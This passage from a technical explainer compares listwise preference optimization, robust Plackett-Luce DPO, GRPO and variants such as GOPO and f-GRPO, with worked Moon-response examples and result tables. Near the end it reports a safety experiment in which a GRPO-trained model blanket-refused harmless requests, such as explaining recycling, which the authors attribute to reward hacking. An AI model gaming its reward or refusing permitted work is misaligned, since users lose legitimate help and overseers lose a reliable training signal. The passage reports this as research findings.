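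The remaining differences also favored long rankings in the f-RPO tests. Haldar and colleagues removed close calls, which would have made the lower places noisy. Even before this filtering, the weakest of their models wrote the last-ranked response for about 80% of prompts. Their main measure covers the order of all five responses, so learning the lower places improves it directly, whereas a win rate depends only on the response the model writes.

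Both sets of experiments used a reward model to rank the responses, so they are a poor guide to human rankings. A reward model gives each response one score, so its rankings never contain the cycles that a panel of people can produce. Near-identical responses also can't split the vote, because that requires judges who disagree. The model's errors are consistent too, so if it overrates long answers, it will do so in every list. People ranking the same five responses would probably agree on the best one more often than on the order of the middle ones, which would make the lower ranks less useful than they were in these experiments.

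Theory doesn't settle how much of a ranking to use. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out that earlier guarantees for learning from several options or rankings don't improve as the feedback gets longer, and can get worse. But these guarantees bound the worst case, so real methods may still benefit from longer feedback.

A ranking can also be unclear because responses differ in several ways at once. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) train on a weighted mixture of separate preferences for criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way averaged 63.3% accuracy on six knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 58.4% when trained with DPO.

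### Training against the worst ranking

Trainers can also keep the full ranking but trust it less. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, assume that up to a share ρ of the probability should belong to rankings other than the one in the data. They train the policy for the worst case. The loss becomes

L = (1 − ρ) × L_PL(given ranking) + ρ × L_PL(worst ranking)

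where L_PL is the Plackett-Luce DPO loss. A list of eight responses has 40,320 possible rankings, but there is no need to try them all. The worst one is always the reverse of the policy's own order, from the lowest implicit reward to the highest.

If the implicit rewards of the Moon responses are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the given ranking has a loss of 1.25 and the worst one, D, C, B, A, has a loss of 6.77. With ρ = 0.05, the combined loss is 1.53. Widening the gaps between the rewards lowers the loss of the given ranking but raises the loss of the worst one, so ever-wider gaps no longer keep lowering the combined loss. With two responses, training stops widening the gap once the implicit rewards give the better response a 95% chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues had the same aim in 2017 when they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

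To test the method, Wu and colleagues corrupted every ranking in the UltraFeedback training data, each of which orders four responses. In one test they swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, and in the other they moved a lower-ranked response to first place. The table shows the Kendall correlation between Qwen3-8B's scores after this training and the clean rankings of test prompts.

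| Training | Clean rankings | Closest neighbors swapped | Wrong response first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 0.316 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 0.362 | 0.322 | 0.103 |
| Robust version, ρ = 0.05 | 0.347 | 0.327 | 0.146 |
| Robust version, ρ = 0.10 | 0.340 | 0.319 | 0.076 |

Swapping close neighbors in every list did little damage, while putting the wrong response first ruined the training. Getting the top place right matters much more than ordering nearly tied responses, which fits Tang and Feng's explanation for why the lower places added little. The robust version helped most when the top place was wrong, but with ρ = 0.10 it did worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce DPO in all three columns, so anyone using it would need a good estimate of how noisy the rankings are. Whole rankings had no clear advantage for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, where DPO scored 0.298 on clean data and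 Plackett-Luce DPO 0.288.

Wu and colleagues then had the policy generate new responses during training, and a reward model ranked them two or four at a time. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained models won.

| Responses per prompt | Correction | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 7.8% | 25.0% |
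| 4 | None | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| 2 | ρ = 0.02 for 0.6B, 0.05 for 8B | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| 4 | ρ = 0.02 for 0.6B, 0.05 for 8B | 10.5% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, ranking four responses instead of two lowered the win rate for both models. Wu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes longer lists more reliable. But the correction also improved training on pairs, and with it, ranking four responses instead of two raised the win rate by only 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger.

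## GRPO: scoring each response against its group

Reinforcement learning can also compare the new responses that a policy writes during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. When responses are graded only as right or wrong, GRPO's updates amount to comparing pairs, even though it has no loss on pairs or rankings.

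### Replacing the value model with an average

GRPO takes four steps for each prompt:

1. The policy writes K responses.
2. A reward model, an AI judge or a checking program scores each one.
3. Subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation gives each response's advantage.
4. An update makes all the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

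The rewards of the four Moon responses have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 1.08, which gives these advantages:

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.375 | 1.27 |
| B | 1 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.12 |
| D | −1 | −1.625 | −1.50 |

PPO compares each reward with an estimate from its value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. The value model is also hard to train, because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward usually arrives only after the last one. GRPO instead compares each reward with the group's mean reward, which is similar to how RRHF compares responses within a list.

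GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. For each token, let the ratio be its probability under the policy in training divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. Training then maximizes the average of

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

minus a KL penalty. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a token in a good response has become 1 + ε times as probable, raising it further earns nothing. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, not a deduction from the reward as in InstructGPT, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

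GRPO averages over the tokens in each response first, then over the responses. If D has 40 tokens, each gets a downward push of about 0.04 before dividing by the group size. If D had 80 tokens, each would get half that, so long bad responses get a lighter penalty per token. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the mistake or to the sound reasoning before it. DeepSeek got better results by scoring each reasoning step separately.

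DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 144,000 math questions, with 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. After training, the majority answer among many attempts was right more often, but the share of questions with at least one right attempt didn't increase. The model had mainly become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

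### What is relative and what isn't

Adding 10 to every reward in a group, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged, but the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. If A's reward rose from 2 to 5, the order would stay the same, but the advantages would become 1.63, −0.17, −0.39 and −1.07, so training would make B less probable even though it is still the second-best response.

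Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 0.99 give the same advantages as the original ones, so four nearly identical responses cause as large an update as four very different ones. If the reward model's scores contain some error, GRPO may therefore make full-strength updates based on noise.

GRPO doesn't train the policy to rank responses in a particular order. The untrained policy ranks the Moon responses B, D, A, C by mean log-probability, but their advantages would be the same if it already ranked them A, B, C, D. In that case, RRHF's ranking loss would be zero, while GRPO would keep adjusting the responses' probabilities. The policy's probabilities matter mainly through sampling, since more probable responses appear in more groups. GRPO does resemble a listwise loss in that each response's advantage depends on the other responses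 in its group.

### When a checker supplies the score

GRPO is now best known for tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek's original experiments used a learned reward model even for mathematics, though a checker had labeled that model's training data.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on how many responses in the group are right. For groups of eight:

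| Right responses | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Pairs with a better and a worse response, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A rare success gets a strong upward push, and a rare failure gets a strong downward one. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that the update is equivalent to contrasting every right response with every wrong one. Even in an evenly split group of eight, 12 of the 28 pairs have no order, because the checker gives a clear correct solution the same score as a clumsy one. A reward model could order those pairs, but it can also give high scores to answers that only sound right.

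The policy learns nothing from a group whose responses are all right or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates from published training data that 44% of groups of eight are like this. It also estimates how large a group must be for its average update to come close to that of a very large group. The group needs about 10 responses if the policy solves the problem half the time, and about 70 if the policy solves it 5% of the time.

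DeepSeek also compared GRPO with training only on the policy's correct responses, weighted equally. GRPO did better on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The result suggests that making bad responses less likely helps, but GRPO also used the reward model's varying scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

### A group of two

The smallest group has two responses. If one is right and the other wrong, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If both are right or both are wrong, the advantages are zero. Training with groups of two therefore uses one preference pair at a time, as in DPO, except that the policy has just written both responses and a checker has labeled them.

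*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO works because of this contrast rather than because a large group gives an accurate average. Two responses to the same prompt share much of their wording, so their updates point partly in the same direction. Subtracting one from the other removes some of the shared noise. If the updates have a 0.8 correlation, this can reduce the variance by up to 64%.

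Compared with large groups, pairs also favor problems that the policy solves about half the time. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a right response in a pair has an average advantage of 1 − p, the chance that the other response is wrong. In a very large group, its advantage is (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 times as large when p is 50% and 4.6 times as large when p is 5%. Large groups therefore give relatively more weight to hard problems and to very easy ones.

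Wu and colleagues trained three models with groups of two and of 16 and tested them on five sets of math problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five sets. They used a subset of DAPO-Math, a larger collection of problems.

| Model and training problems | Untrained | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, 2 / 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 / 8.5 |
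| Qwen-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 / 17.7 |

Groups of two needed an eighth as many responses as groups of 16 and about a fifth of the time. Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance, but that figure includes what the models could do before training. By the averages in the table, groups of two still achieved about 94% of the improvement.

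On hard problems, eight pairs are about as likely as one group of 16 to provide a mix of right and wrong responses within a group, and they use the same number of responses. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a single pair is mixed only 9.5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of eight pairs is mixed is 55%, compared with 56% for a group of 16. In a longer run on MATH, Wu and colleagues replaced pairs in which both responses had the same result. Training on pairs then gave better results than training on groups of 16, and took less time.

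Somewhat larger groups worked better in other experiments. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned better with groups of four than with groups of two, and groups of eight added little. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. The models always learned more per question with larger groups. When total computing was limited, the best group size increased with the limit. These findings are compatible with Wu and colleagues' results, since extra responses can improve learning but not enough to justify the extra computing.

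### How close GRPO is to DPO

Wu and colleagues subtitle their paper "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states more precisely that, without clipping and with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO and DPO both push the probability of the better response in each pair up and that of the worse one down, and differ only in how much they weight each pair.

Gaikwad (2025) compared 33 methods in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* and concluded that GRPO is fundamentally different from DPO, because the weight GRPO gives a pair of responses depends on the rest of the group. For example, in a group of only A and B, their advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. With C and D in the group, the difference is only 0.92. DPO's loss for A and B doesn't depend on C and D.

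These results don't contradict each other, but a difference "only in weight" can matter a lot. LiPO-λ also differs from DPO applied to all pairs only in its weights, and that changed win rates by several points. Unlike DPO's weights, GRPO's advantages don't shrink as the policy separates two responses relative to the reference model, and pairs disappear only when the policy starts getting every response to a prompt right. GRPO also compares responses from the current policy, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs.

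### Ranks instead of scores

Summaries and conversations have no answer key, so GRPO needs a reward model or an AI judge to score them. According to DeepSeek, comparing responses within a group suits reward models because they are trained on comparisons of responses to the same question. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models are better at ranking responses than at measuring how much better one is than another, so training should use only the ranking.

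Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), gives the best response an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them:

advantage = 2 − (place − 1) × 4/(K − 1)

The four Moon responses get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. These values stay the same if A's reward rises to 5, so one extreme score can no longer turn the push on B from positive to negative. GOPO uses the whole ranking but still doesn't make the policy's probabilities follow that order.

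Choi and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with groups of eight, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. GOPO reached GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts before the end of training in all three cases:

| Model | Task | Step at which GOPO matched GRPO's final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Summarizing Reddit posts | 250 |
| Qwen3-4B | Conversation | 175 |
| Qwen3-8B | Summarizing Reddit posts | 100 |

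At those steps, an AI judge preferred the GOPO model's responses to the final GRPO model's 52% of the time, so the early GOPO models were about as good as the finished GRPO ones. When the judge compared the two methods after equal numbers of steps, it preferred GOPO at nearly every point.

Using ranks may not be the only reason GOPO's reward rises sooner. With groups of eight, GOPO's advantages are about 31% larger than GRPO's in root mean square, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker. Choi and colleagues note that GOPO moves away from the reference model faster, and that alone can raise the reward sooner.

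Using ranks also has a drawback. GRPO gives similar advantages to two nearly identical responses with adjacent ranks when the rest of the group is more varied, but GOPO always sets their advantages 0.57 apart in a group of eight. The size of a reward gap can also be useful, as it was in the LiPO experiments. Which approach is better probably depends on how reliable the reward model's gaps are.

*RankBuffer* (2026) points out another problem with AI judges that grade each response separately: their grades within a group often cluster or tie, which gives GRPO little signal for telling the responses apart. Its method has the judge rank the responses in smaller sets, combines these rankings into one for the whole group, and converts each response's place into a reward.

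The judge can also compare every pair, with each response's share of wins used as its reward. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes this method as a baseline. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons. If the judge consistently ranks four responses A, B, C, D, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The spacing is even, as in GOPO. If the judge instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three to D, then A, B and C have equal win rates, so the cycle becomes a tie and no comparison has to be ignored. Each of the three gets an advantage of 0.58, and D gets −1.73.

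A knockout tournament like SLiC's needs only seven comparisons for eight responses. According to *MatrixReward* (2026), Tournament-GRPO shuffles the responses into such tournaments and adds up their scores.

### f-GRPO: splitting the group into two sides

*f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to groups eight months before the f-RPO paper. It counts responses with above-average rewards as preferred and those with below-average rewards as less preferred. A and B are therefore preferred and C and D less preferred, whereas in f-RPO a response can belong partly to both categories.

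The loss has the same form as in f-RPO, so in the reverse KL version, the upward push on a good response fades as its implicit reward rises. This doesn't happen in GRPO. Each response's weight depends on its reward, its advantage and how likely the policy was to generate it.

Because the loss has the same form for preference pairs and for groups, trainers can mix the two:

L = λ × L(preference pairs) + (1 − λ) × L(groups)

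With λ = 1 the policy learns only from existing pairs, and with λ = 0 it learns only from its own scored responses.

On mathematics, f-GRPO's gains over GRPO were small. Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with right-or-wrong rewards and tested it on five sets of problems. The model's average accuracy was 16.5% before training, 37.4% after GRPO, and between 37.5% and 38.6% after six versions of f-GRPO.

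The differences were much larger on a safety task, where the model had to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. No program can check this, so the group-based methods used a small reward model trained on general human preferences. The total score in the table averages robustness against harmful requests and general usefulness. For the three f-divergence methods, the table shows the reverse KL version.

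| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.8 | 38.2 |
| f-GRPO, groups only | 32.5 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 30.3 | 42.7 |
| f-divergence loss, pairs only | 57.1 | 63.9 |
| Half pairs, half groups | 55.4 | 66.3 |

The smaller GRPO model refused even to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. Haldar and colleagues attribute such blanket refusals to reward hacking and argue that preference pairs help prevent it by keeping some of the training independent of the reward model. One kind of automated attack still succeeded against the larger GRPO model 62% of the time.

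Pairs had an advantage in the test because they came from a dataset made for this task, while the reward model did not. The benefit of adding groups to pairs is also uncertain. It raised the larger model's score by 2.4 points but lowered the smaller one's by 1.7, and another version trained only on pairs scored 66.1 with the larger model, almost as high as the best mixture.

Haldar and colleagues prove that, with very large groups and ideal optimization, most versions of f-GRPO keep raising the average reward until the policy writes only the highest-scoring responses. GRPO always leaves some probability on below-average responses. f-GRPO's behavior is an advantage when the scores come from a correct checker, but a risk when they come from a flawed reward model, as OpenAI's overoptimized summaries showed.

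### Pairs, groups and rankings in practice

DeepSeek's 2024 math model went through SFT and then GRPO, with no training on preference pairs in between and no ranking loss. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which brought the method wide attention. According to Choi and colleagues, large training projects increasingly have several stages of reinforcement learning, often starting with tasks a program can check and moving on to tasks that depend on preferences. Projects that use GRPO in the later stages have mostly kept its original formula for the advantage.

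Training directly on preferences still usually uses pairs, as when Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO. Haldar and colleagues, who introduced f-RPO in October 2026, described training on rankings as "underexplored in practice" compared with training on pairs. But when a reward model scores a GRPO group, the scores already rank the responses, apart from any ties, so GOPO can use that order without extra judgments.
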